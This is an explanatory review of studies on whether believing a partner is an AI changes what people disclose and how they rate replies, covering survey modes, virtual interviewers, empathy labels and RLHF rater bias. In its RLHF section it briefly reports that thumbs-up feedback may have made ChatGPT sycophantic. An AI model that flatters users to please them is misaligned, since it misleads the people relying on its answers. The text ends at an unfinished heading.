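# Whether believing the partner is a machine changes what people reveal and how they rate it

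## The question, the theories and the terms

Chatbots, automated interviewers and customer-service programs now produce sentences that people used to hear only from one another, such as "I'm sorry to hear that." ChatGPT opened with those words when researchers had it reply to a 28-year-old who had written to a medical forum, worried about a narrowed aorta. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) showed replies of this sort to people online and asked them to imagine being the patient. Some participants read that a physician had written the reply, others that a chatbot had. Those who believed a physician had written it found the same words more empathic.

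Psychologists, survey methodologists and computer scientists have asked for decades whether people confide more, lie more easily, criticise more bluntly or rate more harshly when they believe they are dealing with a machine. The answer matters to clinics because a patient who hides his drinking from a doctor might admit it to a program. It also matters to companies that build AI systems, because they train their models partly on people's judgments of a machine's replies, and what those people believe they are judging could affect their judgments.

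### Belief and source

Partner belief is whether a participant thinks their partner is a human or a machine. The actual source is the person or machine that produced the words the participant receives. In daily life the two nearly always change together. Someone who turns from a friend to a chatbot believes they have a different kind of partner and also receives different words, so a change in their behaviour could come from either.

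Ruben and colleagues pulled them apart. They took 65 patients' questions from the forum, each with a reply by a physician and a reply by ChatGPT, and randomly varied both the reply and the author named above it. Each participant read one question with one reply and rated its empathy from 1 to 5. The mean ratings were:

| | Readers believe a physician wrote it | Readers believe a chatbot wrote it |
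|---|---|---|
| **A chatbot really wrote it** | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| **A physician really wrote it** | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Each row shows ratings of the same replies under different beliefs about who wrote them. The ratings differ by 0.35 points for the chatbot's replies and 0.25 for the physicians'. This difference is a label effect, which is a change in a rating or behaviour that comes only from saying that a partner or text is human or AI. The chatbot's replies score about one point higher than the physicians' within each column, where the belief is the same.

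The table shows that the chatbot's wording raised its rating by about a point, but readers' knowledge that it was a chatbot lowered the rating by about a third of that. A study without the two mismatched cells would have compared only honestly labelled chatbot replies (3.30) with honestly labelled physician replies (2.58). From the chatbot's lead of 0.72, a careless reader might have concluded that people like sympathy better when they know it comes from a program. Only a design that varies the belief and holds the words fixed can measure the effect of the belief.

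Even then, experimenters can't ensure that participants believe what they are told. Studies therefore usually ask participants afterwards who wrote the text and drop those who answer wrongly. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept 1,454 after this and two other checks. Of those who remained, 978 had seen a physician's label and 476 a chatbot's. This imbalance could bias the comparison if the checks removed more people, or different kinds of people, under one label. Participants may also believe a label only in part. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the labels were assigned at random. Readers again found replies with a human label more empathic, but less so if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit them.

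Keeping the partner's words the same is harder in a conversation, because a participant who opens up gets different replies from one who does not. One solution is to use a script, as von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) did in *It doesn’t matter what you are!*. Every participant talked to the same animated woman, who spoke five pre-recorded sentences. The researchers told half of the participants that she was a program and the other half that she copied the movements of a person in another room. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It’s Only a Computer*, allowed a freer exchange. Their animated interviewer asked about sleep, mood and symptoms, and could respond with "I'm sorry to hear that". For some participants she ran automatically. For others the researchers used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person operates what looks like an automatic system. Separately, they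 randomly assigned participants to be told that a computer or a human was in control. The hidden operators were not supposed to know what a participant had been told, and the researchers excluded 21 sessions in which an operator had found out.

### What people hold back, and how large a difference is

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal facts, thoughts or feelings. Researchers measure it by counting words or admissions, by having coders judge how intimate an answer is, or by asking people how willing they felt to speak. These measures can disagree, since an evasive answer may contain many words but reveal little.

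Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, such as reporting fewer drinks than one had or more gym visits than one made. Impression management is deliberately presenting oneself favourably to an audience. Psychologists distinguish it from self-deception, a flattering view of oneself that one sincerely holds. The distinction matters here because an audience should affect only impression management. Gratch and colleagues measured both and found that participants who believed a computer controlled the interviewer scored lower on impression management than those who believed a human did. The two groups did not differ reliably in self-deception.

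To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean. The result is a standardised effect size, written d, or g when it includes a correction for small samples. Suppose that readers give a reply an average of 3.6 under a human label and 3.3 under an AI label, and that the standard deviation in each group is 1.0. Then d = (3.6 − 3.3) / 1.0 = 0.3. If the readers agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same gap would give d = 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With an effect of 0.3, the two groups mostly overlap. If their scores follow bell curves, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other about 58% of the time.

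A standardised effect size is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, so it depends on which scores are used to measure the spread. Ruben and colleagues call the effect of their labels large, but they seem to have analysed averages for each question, not individual readers' ratings. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between readers, which shrinks the spread and makes the same gap produce a larger effect size. Reported values can also be wrong. Gratch and colleagues report d = 0.75 for the effect of belief on fear of negative evaluation, which is the worry that the interviewer will think badly of you. Their group means are 16.54 under the computer description and 18.61 under the human one, and their standard errors imply a standard deviation of roughly 5.4. These figures give a d of about 0.4, which is still a respectable effect but only about half the size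 reported.

### Three theories

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford, gave the best-known reason to expect that partner belief matters little. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically and without noticing, even when they consider it unreasonable. This position became known as "computers are social actors". Its explanation is evolutionary. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people developed habits of responding to social behaviour without first checking where it comes from. A machine that uses language, takes turns and fills a role such as tutor triggers these habits. People can override them by reasoning, as a frightened viewer does by repeating that it is only a movie, but this takes effort and tends to fail when they are tired or busy. On this view,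 telling people that their partner is a program should change their behaviour little if the social cues stay the same, because they mostly will not use that information.

The evidence for this view came from an older generation of machines. As *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, the classic experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. The most famous finding, that people are polite to a computer, did not reappear when Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants. An earlier study also raised a difficulty for the theory. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave everyone an identical interaction, but participants who were told they were dealing with a computer responded differently from those who were told they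 were dealing with its programmer. Sundar and Nass reasonably took this as evidence that people respond to the computer itself and not to an imagined programmer behind it. But it also means that a statement about the partner changed behaviour while the interaction stayed the same. Only a weaker version of the theory can still hold, that believing the partner is human does not generally make responses *more* social.

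The psychologist Jim Blascovich gave belief a larger role. In his threshold model of social influence (2002), a partner influences someone socially only when that person has enough reason to feel they are having a meaningful exchange with another mind. That reason can come from believing that a human is behind the partner and from how realistically the partner behaves. One can make up for the other, so a partner believed to be human has social influence even as a crude cartoon figure, whereas one believed to be a program has to behave very realistically to reach the same threshold. The threshold also depends on the type of response. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, summarise the model as predicting that, when behaviour is equally realistic, people's deliberate responses are stronger if they believe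 the partner is human, but their automatic, low-level reactions are the same either way.

If Blascovich's model is right, the label should affect deliberate acts, such as choosing what to admit or how to phrase a criticism, but have little or no effect on reflexes. Its effect should also shrink as machines improve, because a highly realistic partner can pass the threshold whatever people believe about it. Results from the stiff animated figures of the 2000s may therefore exaggerate how much belief affects someone talking to a fluent chatbot today.

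The third theory predicts that people open up when they think nobody is judging them. Gratch and colleagues state it most precisely. They distinguish the "mere presence" of another person in the room from the "mere belief" that somebody is observing and evaluating one's answers at that moment, and argue that removing the belief is enough to make people franker. An older survey technique illustrates the difference: the interviewer sits across the table and reads out the question, but the respondent writes the answer on a sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, though they know someone will read the sheet eventually. An automatic interviewer can also remove the sense of being judged while keeping the friendly questions and nods. One participant who had heard about a human operator complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

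On this evaluation-concern account, people reveal more when they believe nobody is judging them, whether or not the partner is a machine. The two descriptions that Gratch and colleagues gave their participants differed in both respects, because the human version included a colleague next door who could see and hear everything. Their result therefore cannot show whether participants were reluctant to confide in a human or to confide while a stranger listened. If the account is right, someone who expects a company's staff to read his chatbot conversations would also hold back with the chatbot, mainly about embarrassing things rather than about topics like his favourite film.

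Blascovich's model and the evaluation-concern account both imply that people may disclose more to a partner they believe is a machine, because a partner with less social influence also inhibits them less. Only Blascovich's model ties the difference to how realistically the machine behaves. Von der Pütten and colleagues tested this by having their animated woman either nod while people spoke or just stare. Nodding nearly doubled the average number of words people spoke, from 119 to 226. What participants believed about her made no reliable difference to how much they said or how intimate it was. It affected only one of the many measures, with those who thought they had faced a program reporting more feelings such as shame and fear. Von der Pütten and colleagues saw these results as support for a version of the social-actors view in which more humanlike behaviour draws stronger responses. The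 support is weaker than it looks, because the view predicts that belief makes no difference, and a study can fail to find a difference because it is too small. With 83 participants, this one had a good chance of detecting only effects of about d = 0.6 or more. Recent results are also mixed. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026) reports that an AI partner surpassed human partners at creating closeness, but only when it was labelled as human.

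All three theories were made to explain encounters, and they fit less well when a person only reads a text and rates it. Someone reading a medical reply labelled with its source has no partner to impress. The Modality, Agency, Interactivity and Navigability model, which Zhou and colleagues mention, suits this case better. According to the model, people use different rules of thumb to judge a message's credibility depending on whether its source is a human or an algorithm. A reader might think that machines are accurate, or that they cannot care, and adjust the rating accordingly.

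### From human judgments to a trained model

Developers use such marks to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data, which record which of two or more responses a person judged better, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts human judgments by scoring responses. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that some methods skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly. The people who judge the responses, called raters, are often paid workers but can be ordinary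 users. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ChatGPT showing a user two responses and asking which is better. Users also give absolute ratings, such as a score or a thumbs up or down for a single response. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update of ChatGPT, and later concluded that this may have helped make the model sycophantic, or too eager to please.

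A reward model learns from responses and their ratings, not from the raters' reasons. If a rater marks down "I'm sorry to hear that" because sympathy from a machine strikes him as hollow, the data include his low rating but not the reason for it. The risk is greatest for tone, where there is no correct answer to check the rating against, and Lambert describes preference training as largely concerned with style, including warmth. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the situation, and a belief about who wrote the text could well be such a cue. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That figure reflects inconsistency among raters and doesn't estimate the effect of beliefs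 about authorship. Training can also amplify a slight bias in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined how models that stand in for human judges respond to features such as length, jargon and flattery, and found that their preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

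## Survey comparisons: answering a person, a form or a computer

Psychiatrists were among the first to use computers to interview people. In the early 1970s John Greist, a psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues wrote a program that interviewed suicidal patients and estimated whether each would attempt suicide. The first 22 patients preferred it to talking to a physician. Time's *A computer may know* reported that the program grew to include hundreds of depressed patients, and that the team compared the computer's predictions with those of therapists in 72 cases. The computer was better than experienced clinicians at identifying patients who would attempt suicide, but slightly worse at identifying those who would not.

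Levine, Ancil and Roberts, in *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, reported a similar result with 102 patients admitted to hospital after deliberately harming themselves. Each patient answered questions on a computer about depression and suicidal thoughts, then saw a psychiatrist. The computer questionnaire predicted suicidality better than the psychiatrist did.

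The computer's better predictions don't prove that patients told it what they hid from the doctor. Greist's program fed the answers into a mathematical model, and a formula can outperform a clinician who has heard the same things. Levine and colleagues also found that a patient's personality influenced the psychiatrist's impression of the symptoms, which could happen however frank the patient was. To find out whether people admit more, researchers have to ask the same questions by different methods and compare the answers.

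### Drugs and sex in Cook County

*Asking Sensitive Questions* (Tourangeau and Smith, 1996) reports one of the clearest comparisons of survey modes, or ways of asking questions. In 1994, interviewers took laptops to homes in and around Chicago and questioned adults aged 18 to 45 about their health, sex lives and drug use. The researchers had randomly assigned each household to one of three modes. In the first, the interviewer read the questions from the screen and typed in the answers. In the second, respondents read the questions and typed the answers themselves. In the third, they did the same but also heard a recording of a female interviewer reading each question through earphones.

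The analysis covered 339 people. The percentages who admitted to each behaviour were:

| | Interviewer asks and types | Respondent reads and types | Respondent reads, listens and types |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marijuana, ever** | 44.8 | 58.0 | 66.3 |
| **Cocaine, ever** | 11.3 | 11.4 | 20.4 |
| **Oral sex, past five years** | 51.5 | 64.6 | 75.3 |
| **Anal sex, past five years** | 4.8 | 9.8 | 20.2 |

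About two-thirds of the people who listened and typed admitted to having used marijuana, against fewer than half of those who answered the interviewer. The differences were statistically significant for marijuana and both sexual practices, but not for cocaine or for drug use over the past month, which few people admitted to.

Some caution is needed with the earphone figures because those respondents were better educated than the others, though adjusting for education did not change the conclusions. The earphone version also needed faster laptops, which the researchers gave to a separate group of eight interviewers, so in the main round of fieldwork both the interviewers and the mode differed. The first two columns are easier to compare because the same interviewers handled both modes.

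All three groups had a computer in front of them and an interviewer in the room. When respondents typed their own answers, the interviewer had instructions to do paperwork and not look at the screen. The first column differs from the other two in whether the interviewer learned the answers. Respondents did not have to form a new belief about whether they were dealing with a person or a machine.

An experiment by Jared Jobe and colleagues, which Tourangeau and Smith describe, separated the effect of using a computer from the effect of privacy more fully. It covered 1,000 women in Chicago and used four modes: an interviewer with paper, an interviewer with a laptop, a self-completed paper form and a self-completed computer form. Women who filled in the form themselves, on paper or on a screen, gave clearly different answers from those who were interviewed, above all about sexual behaviour. Using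 a computer made little difference to what they reported.

Most earlier comparisons removed the interviewer and introduced the computer at the same time. In one British survey, people reported drinking about 35% more alcohol to a computer than to an interviewer. Men in treatment for drinking problems reported about 30% more to a computer than to medical staff. Would-be blood donors also admitted more risk factors for HIV to a computer. A study at a genitourinary clinic, however, compared a computer, a paper form and a physician. Patients reported the most symptoms to the computer, fewer on paper and the fewest to the physician. The computer may therefore have some advantage over paper, though a smaller one than over a physician.

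### When people exaggerate

Men may want to report more sexual partners than they had, and women fewer. This makes partner counts a useful exception to the usual assumption that people hide embarrassing things, and that the survey mode drawing more admissions therefore gets more honest answers. The totals can also be checked, because in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, both sexes must have the same average number of opposite-sex partners. In Cook County, the men surveyed reported an average of 8.4 over their lifetimes and the women 4.8.

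Tourangeau and Smith predicted that with more privacy, women would report more sexual partners and men fewer, bringing their averages closer together. The averages moved roughly that way. Women who typed their answers without audio reported between 16% and 48% more partners than women who told an interviewer, depending on the period asked about. Men who typed their answers without audio reported between 10% and 46% fewer than men who told an interviewer. With audio, women's numbers rose further, while men's hardly changed except for the past year, when they were a quarter lower. Treating every increase as a gain in honesty would mean counting the men's lower numbers as a failure of the private mode.

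The pattern depended heavily on which statements respondents had judged just before. Half first gave their opinion of restrictive statements, such as "Casual sexual relations are unwise and often dangerous", and the other half of permissive ones. After the restrictive statements, the mode had a large effect, and the gap between the sexes disappeared when people typed their own answers. After the permissive statements, the mode made little difference and the gap remained. This fits the evaluation-concern account, since an interviewer should inhibit people most when they have just been reminded that others might disapprove. But the groups were small, with about 104 men spread over three modes and two sets of statements, or about 17 per combination. If the statements are ignored, the difference between men's and women's reactions to the mode was not statistically significant.

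The answer options affected the number of recent partners people reported more than the mode did. Some respondents chose from a list that ran 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and "5 or more", and others from a list that ran from 0 through "1–4" and "5–9" up to "100 or more". The first group reported an average of 1.4 partners in the past year and the second 3.4, while averages across the three modes ranged only from 1.9 to 2.3. People apparently took the middle of the list as a sign of what was normal. Because a detail of layout can have such a large effect, comparisons between two modes call for caution when the modes differ in more than who or what receives the answers.

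### Why the pooled studies disagree

The meta-analysis *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994 and found that people disclosed more on a computer, with an average effect of d = 0.33. The results varied far more than chance would explain. Removing the six most extreme studies lowered the average to 0.21.

The comparison group explains much of the variation. The computer's advantage in disclosure was d = 0.62 over a face-to-face interview and d = 0.20 over a paper form. Under the bell curves described earlier, a random person at the computer would disclose more than a random person in an interview about 67% of the time, and more than a random person with a paper form about 56% of the time. The two d values come from partly different studies, so the difference between them is only approximate, but it suggests that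 most of the computer's advantage over an interview comes from removing the interviewer.

Weisband and Kiesler also found that the effect was larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16), and especially large among medical and psychiatric patients. It shrank over the years, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to a much lower value in those from 1992 to 1994. One possible explanation is that people grew used to computers and more wary of them, but in that case the effect should have been smaller among students, who knew computers better than most, than among other adults, and it was not. Another is that many early programs did not let people go back and change an answer, as they could on paper, so some of the extra disclosure may have been answers that people would have deleted if they could.

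Later meta-analyses mostly compared computers with paper, and several found almost no difference. Wendy Richman and colleagues (1999) looked mainly at personality scales and scales that measure social desirability bias, and found a small and generally insignificant advantage for computers. Dodou and de Winter (2014) concluded that social desirability is the same in offline, online and paper surveys. Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan (2007) estimated that people reported sensitive things about 1.08 times as often on a computer as on paper, but they had only ten samples.

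Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, included only studies in which respondents filled in the form themselves, on paper or on a computer, and only reports of specific behaviours such as drug use, shoplifting or paid sex. From 460 comparisons with about 125,000 participants, they estimated that people admitted to these behaviours 1.19 times as often on a computer. They call this figure an odds ratio, but their formula divides the percentage who admitted to a behaviour on a computer by the percentage who did so on paper. If 10% of people admit to something on paper, about 12% would admit to it on a computer.

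The increase was clearest for sexual behaviour (1.29) and substance use (1.17). It was smaller and not statistically significant for delinquency and for having been a victim of violence or abuse. Within the American samples, the gap between computer and paper was wider for more sensitive behaviours, such as heroin use, than for milder ones, such as smoking. It was also wider when people answered alone than in a group. In a full classroom, a neighbour can read a screen at least as easily as paper.

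Gnambs and Kaspar describe their effect as considerably larger than the 1.08 of the 2007 analysis, but they base this on a value of 1.51 from a statistical model with several adjustments. That value is the model's prediction for a behaviour of medium sensitivity in 2008, near the end of a curve fitted through the survey years, and not an average of what the studies observed. It is fairer to compare 1.08 with 1.19, and both are small.

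*Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* (2017), a later paper by the same two researchers, examined questionnaires about personality, psychological symptoms and social desirability. The overall difference between computer and paper was 0.01, or practically zero. This is compatible with their earlier result because the outcomes are different. People who tick a box for cocaine use admit to a particular illegal act, while those who rate themselves as fairly conscientious reveal little, and an overly kind rating may come from self-deception rather than impression management.

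Some individual experiments find that the medium affects scores on such scales. *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires* reports a randomised study in which people scored lower on social desirability online than on paper, and lower when anonymous than when named. Anonymous web users scored lowest, and named respondents using pen and paper scored highest. The near-zero average across many samples suggests that going online does not reliably reduce socially desirable answers. Anonymity is separate from the medium, since people can answer anonymously on paper or give their names to a website.

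### Checking the answers against the truth

Few researchers have been able to compare answers with an independent record. Comparisons with clinic counts suggest that women reported fewer than half of their abortions in the National Survey of Family Growth, a large American survey. Tourangeau and Smith cite several studies in which women reported more abortions on forms they filled in themselves. Since the interviews missed so many, the higher totals from the forms are probably more accurate. A pilot study for the National Survey found that women reported only slightly more abortions to a computer with audio than to an interviewer.

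*Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008) reports an experiment with recent graduates whose university records were available to the researchers. The researchers randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice on the telephone or a website, and asked about matters that included their academic performance. According to Gnambs and Kaspar's summary, graduates concealed bad grades and low averages less often on the website than with the telephone interviewer, so in this experiment more admissions did mean more accurate answers.

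Some studies have also checked people's answers against medical tests. In one described by Gnambs and Kaspar, reports of risky sexual behaviour predicted infections better when people answered a computer with audio than when they answered an interviewer. In another, from Thailand, biological tests for drug use agreed somewhat better with answers given on a computer than with answers given on paper, but the researchers compared the figures only descriptively. The direct evidence for a computer over a paper form is therefore weaker than the evidence for either over an interviewer.

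Some evidence also suggests that more disclosure is not always better. Yphtach Lelkes and colleagues (2012) found that anonymous respondents reported more undesirable behaviour but did so less accurately, perhaps because people who cannot be held to their answers take less care over them. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that some common techniques for encouraging honesty confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive. For instance, a strong assurance of secrecy might alert respondents to a danger they had not thought of.

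### What else changes with the mode

Suppose a woman tells a computer about an abortion that she would not have mentioned to an interviewer. She may have felt that the computer would not judge her. But she could also have been unwilling to speak aloud with her husband in the next room, or have needed more time to think than a conversation allowed. She knows the researchers will have her answer whether she gives it to a computer or an interviewer. Switching to a computer changes her privacy, her pace and the form of the question as well as her belief about who is asking, and any of these could change her answer.

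Tourangeau and Smith group these influences under privacy, mental effort and legitimacy. Effort matters because written questions may be hard to read for people with little schooling, whereas a recorded voice lets them listen without giving up their privacy. People may also spend longer on each question when a computer shows them one at a time than when they can skim a paper form. Legitimacy means that the survey seems important and scientific, an impression a laptop could create by itself in the 1990s. In one national study, young Americans admitted to more problems with alcohol when the interviewer used a laptop than when she used paper, even though a human heard every answer. Weisband and Kiesler mention an experiment in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people as the real interviewer did.

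People's preference for a mode is also weak evidence that they answer more candidly in it. A group of patients who took a standard psychiatric interview by computer found it less embarrassing than the ordinary version, but gave much the same diagnostic information. Comfort might still matter if it made people more willing to take part, since those with the most to hide may be the first to refuse. In Cook County, though, the mode made little difference to participation, with between 55% and 58% of eligible people completing the interview in each of the three modes. The researchers had assigned the modes before contacting anyone, so they could have detected a difference if one mode had driven people away.

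These distinctions matter for interviews led by a language model, which asks questions by text or voice and chooses its next question based on the last answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built such an interviewer and used it to ask people about their work with AI, so the interviewer was itself an example of the technology being discussed. The older studies give reason to expect that people would admit more to an AI interviewer than to a human one, at least about embarrassing behaviour and if they trust that nobody is listening in. They give much less reason to expect an advantage over a plain web form, which already removes the human interviewer.

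An AI interviewer could even do worse than a form, because reactions such as "That must have been difficult" may remind people that they are being observed. Gratch and colleagues expect it to do better, because such reactions can build a rapport that a form lacks. Their argument is plausible for open questions, where a friendly follow-up may draw out a longer story. It is less persuasive for a yes-or-no question about cocaine, where rapport can add little once the person feels safe.

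A randomised comparison would need at least three groups, all given the same opening questions: a human interviewer, an AI interviewer and a form. Without the form group, any gain in candour with the AI could come simply from the absence of a human. Longer answers would not prove greater candour, because an interviewer that asks more follow-up questions will collect more words even from people who are hiding just as much. Even with three groups, the comparison could not separate the effect of what people believe about their partner from the effect of who or what is actually asking the questions.

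## Conversation experiments on self-disclosure

People who think they are talking to a machine are usually right, so researchers have to mislead some participants to study the effect of the belief alone. Gratch and colleagues did this with the animated interviewer described earlier. They recruited 239 adults through the classified-ads website Craigslist, and each participant sat alone in a room and talked aloud to the woman on the screen. She began with easy questions, such as where they came from, then asked about sleep and symptoms, and finished with questions meant to cheer them up, such as what they were most proud of.

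Before the interview, the experimenter told some participants, chosen at random, that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer and that "a complex series of equations" picked her responses. The others heard that she was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room would watch and listen to them and speak through her by choosing from recorded questions and replies. Both groups heard that the system preserved their anonymity. In both groups, either the program or a hidden operator could actually be controlling her.

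Afterwards the participants filled in questionnaires measuring fear of the interviewer's bad opinion, impression management, and how easy the system was to use. The fear questionnaire covered, for example, whether they had been afraid she would notice their shortcomings. The table below gives the mean scores, counting each participant once by what they were told controlled the interviewer and once by what actually did.

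| | Told a computer was in control | Told a human was in control | A computer really was | A human really was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fear of negative evaluation** | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.95 | 17.19 |
| **Impression management** | 56.29 | 59.76 | 58.38 | 57.68 |
| **Usability (0 to 100)** | 72.46 | 68.54 | 67.16 | 73.85 |

Participants who believed a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid and less concerned with looking good. Whether a computer or a person actually controlled it made no detectable difference to either score. The automatic version made more mistakes, which apparently annoyed participants, and they rated its usability almost seven points lower.

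As noted earlier, the paper's d of 0.75 for fear is about twice what its means and standard errors imply. Its significance test confirms this. The test produces a statistic, F, which compares the difference between the groups with the spread within them. For two groups of similar size, d is roughly 2√(F/df), where df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of participants minus the number of groups. With F = 4.90 and df = 130, d is 0.39. The same formula reproduces the paper's two values for usability, 0.30 and 0.52, so the 0.75 is probably a mistake. With a d of 0.39, a random participant who believed a human was in control would have about a 61% chance of being more afraid than one who believed a computer was in control. With a d of 0.75, the chance would be 70%.

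The formula gives 0.33 for impression management. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but the F of 3.88 is just below the usual threshold.

The analysis also excludes many participants. The researchers removed the 21 sessions in which an operator found out what the participant had been told, and everyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer about whether a computer or a human had been in control. The paper's figures imply that about 64 people, or 29% of those still in the sample, gave the wrong answer. After further exclusions for nine technical failures and eleven unfinished questionnaires, the result for fear is based on 134 people.

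Removing the 64 disbelievers could have produced part of the effect. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but what people concluded about the interviewer also depended on their character and on how the conversation went. A wary man who was told that a computer was in control might suspect that somebody was watching and worry about what they thought of him. He would tick "human" at the end, and his high fear score would be removed from the computer group. A relaxed woman in the other group might decide that the puppet story was nonsense and tick "computer", which would remove her low score from the human group. Both removals would widen the gap. The researchers could have avoided this by comparing everyone according to what they had been told, whether or not they believed it. That comparison would understate the effect of belief, but it would keep the randomly assigned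 groups intact.

A companion article by Gale Lucas and colleagues in *Computers in Human Behavior* (2014) added evidence that did not come from questionnaires. Observers rated participants who believed they were talking to a computer as more willing to disclose, and these participants showed sadness more intensely. The article appears to draw on the same interviews, so it adds new measures but not an independent sample. An announcement from the University of Southern California, where Lucas worked, described people as "more honest about their symptoms" when they believed no human was observing. That honesty is inferred, because the researchers did not check what participants said against their medical records.

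The puppet story introduced a human partner and an observer together. At least one participant seemed to care about the partner, saying of the supposedly automatic interviewer, "This is way better than talking to a person." To separate the two influences, a third group could have been told that a computer ran the interviewer while a colleague watched from the next room. If that group were as afraid as the one that heard the puppet story, being watched would explain the effect, and whether a person or a computer asked the questions would hardly matter.

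### Soldiers, symptoms and forms

People might also disclose more to an interviewer they believe is automated than they do on a form, which the older survey experiments could not test. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) made this comparison with American soldiers in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*. Soldiers have good reason to hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), because the official health form they fill in after a deployment goes into their military records, and many fear they will lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms.

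The first study involved 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. They answered questions about three core symptoms of PTSD: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on edge. They did this on the official form, on an anonymous computer version, and in a conversation with the virtual interviewer, which they were told nobody would observe. Two coders decided whether each spoken answer amounted to a yes or a no. Technical failures removed five people. The remaining 24 reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the interviewer.

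The interviewer's questions were easier to say yes to. The form asked soldiers whether they had been through something so frightening, horrible or upsetting that they had had nightmares about it in the past month, while the interviewer asked, "Can you tell me about any bad dreams you've had about your experiences". A second study, with 132 serving soldiers and veterans, therefore used the interviewer's wording on the anonymous form too. The gap shrank (1.21 symptoms against 1.05) and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

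Lucas and colleagues put more weight on a subgroup. Participants had also filled in a longer PTSD checklist, and those who scored below the median reported 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer but only 0.17 on the form. Those above the median reported about 1.9 either way. The researchers suggest that the interviewer could detect people whom ordinary screening misses. That may be so, but the pattern could also come from how the groups were formed. Some people who score low on one questionnaire played down their symptoms that day or read the questions narrowly, and they will tend to score low on another questionnaire in the same sitting. On a different kind of measure, the low scorers' results will move up towards the average and the high scorers' will move down. A general rise of 0.16 symptoms, combined with a shift of about 0.2 towards the average in each group, would give almost exactly the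 reported figures.

Everyone also completed the anonymous form before meeting the interviewer, so the form may have reminded them of symptoms that they then mentioned in conversation. Open questions also invite stories, in which a coder may find a symptom that the speaker would not have ticked on the form. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They attribute the result to rapport, arguing that the interviewer's nods and sympathetic remarks encourage people to say more than anonymity alone would.

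Rapport may wear off, or even make people less candid. Gratch and colleagues cite a 2013 dissertation by Vardoulakis, who followed patients using health-tracking systems over time. Those who dealt with a virtual human gave increasingly flattering accounts of themselves, while those who used a text-based system gave less flattering ones. Patients may start trying to impress the virtual human as it becomes familiar.

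### The same benefits from a supposed chatbot

Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) asked whether people also benefit from confiding in a machine. Ho writes in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that participants chatted online about either a personal concern and their feelings about it, or their schedule for the day. Every partner was human, but the researchers told randomly chosen participants that they were talking to a chatbot.

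Ho and her colleagues found that people who talked about their feelings ended the conversation happier and more optimistic than those who described their schedule. They also felt better understood and warmer towards their partner. These benefits were the same whether people believed they were talking to a chatbot or a human, and people disclosed just as much to either. The researchers explain this with the social-actors view.

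The experiment was too small to support such a strong conclusion. *Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper about a companion chatbot, reports that it had 98 participants. With about 49 people under each label, it had a good chance of detecting an effect of the label only if the effect was nearly 0.6 standard deviations or more. The claim that the benefits were *equal* is even harder to establish, because it requires comparing the benefit of discussing feelings rather than schedules with a supposed chatbot to the same benefit with a supposed human. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the researchers were likely to detect a difference between those benefits only if it was more than a full standard deviation.

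Ho and her colleagues used human partners because the chatbots of the time could not reply well enough to someone in distress. Their result therefore applies to people who receive a human's replies but think a machine wrote them. It cannot show that a real chatbot would have helped as much.

Ho's later doctoral dissertation, *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions* (2018), did find differences. Ho varied whether participants believed their partner was a chatbot or a human, and whether the replies validated or dismissed their feelings. Participants' immediate reactions depended only on the type of reply, but what they disclosed and how they fared afterwards depended on which partner they believed they had.

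### Making friends with a label

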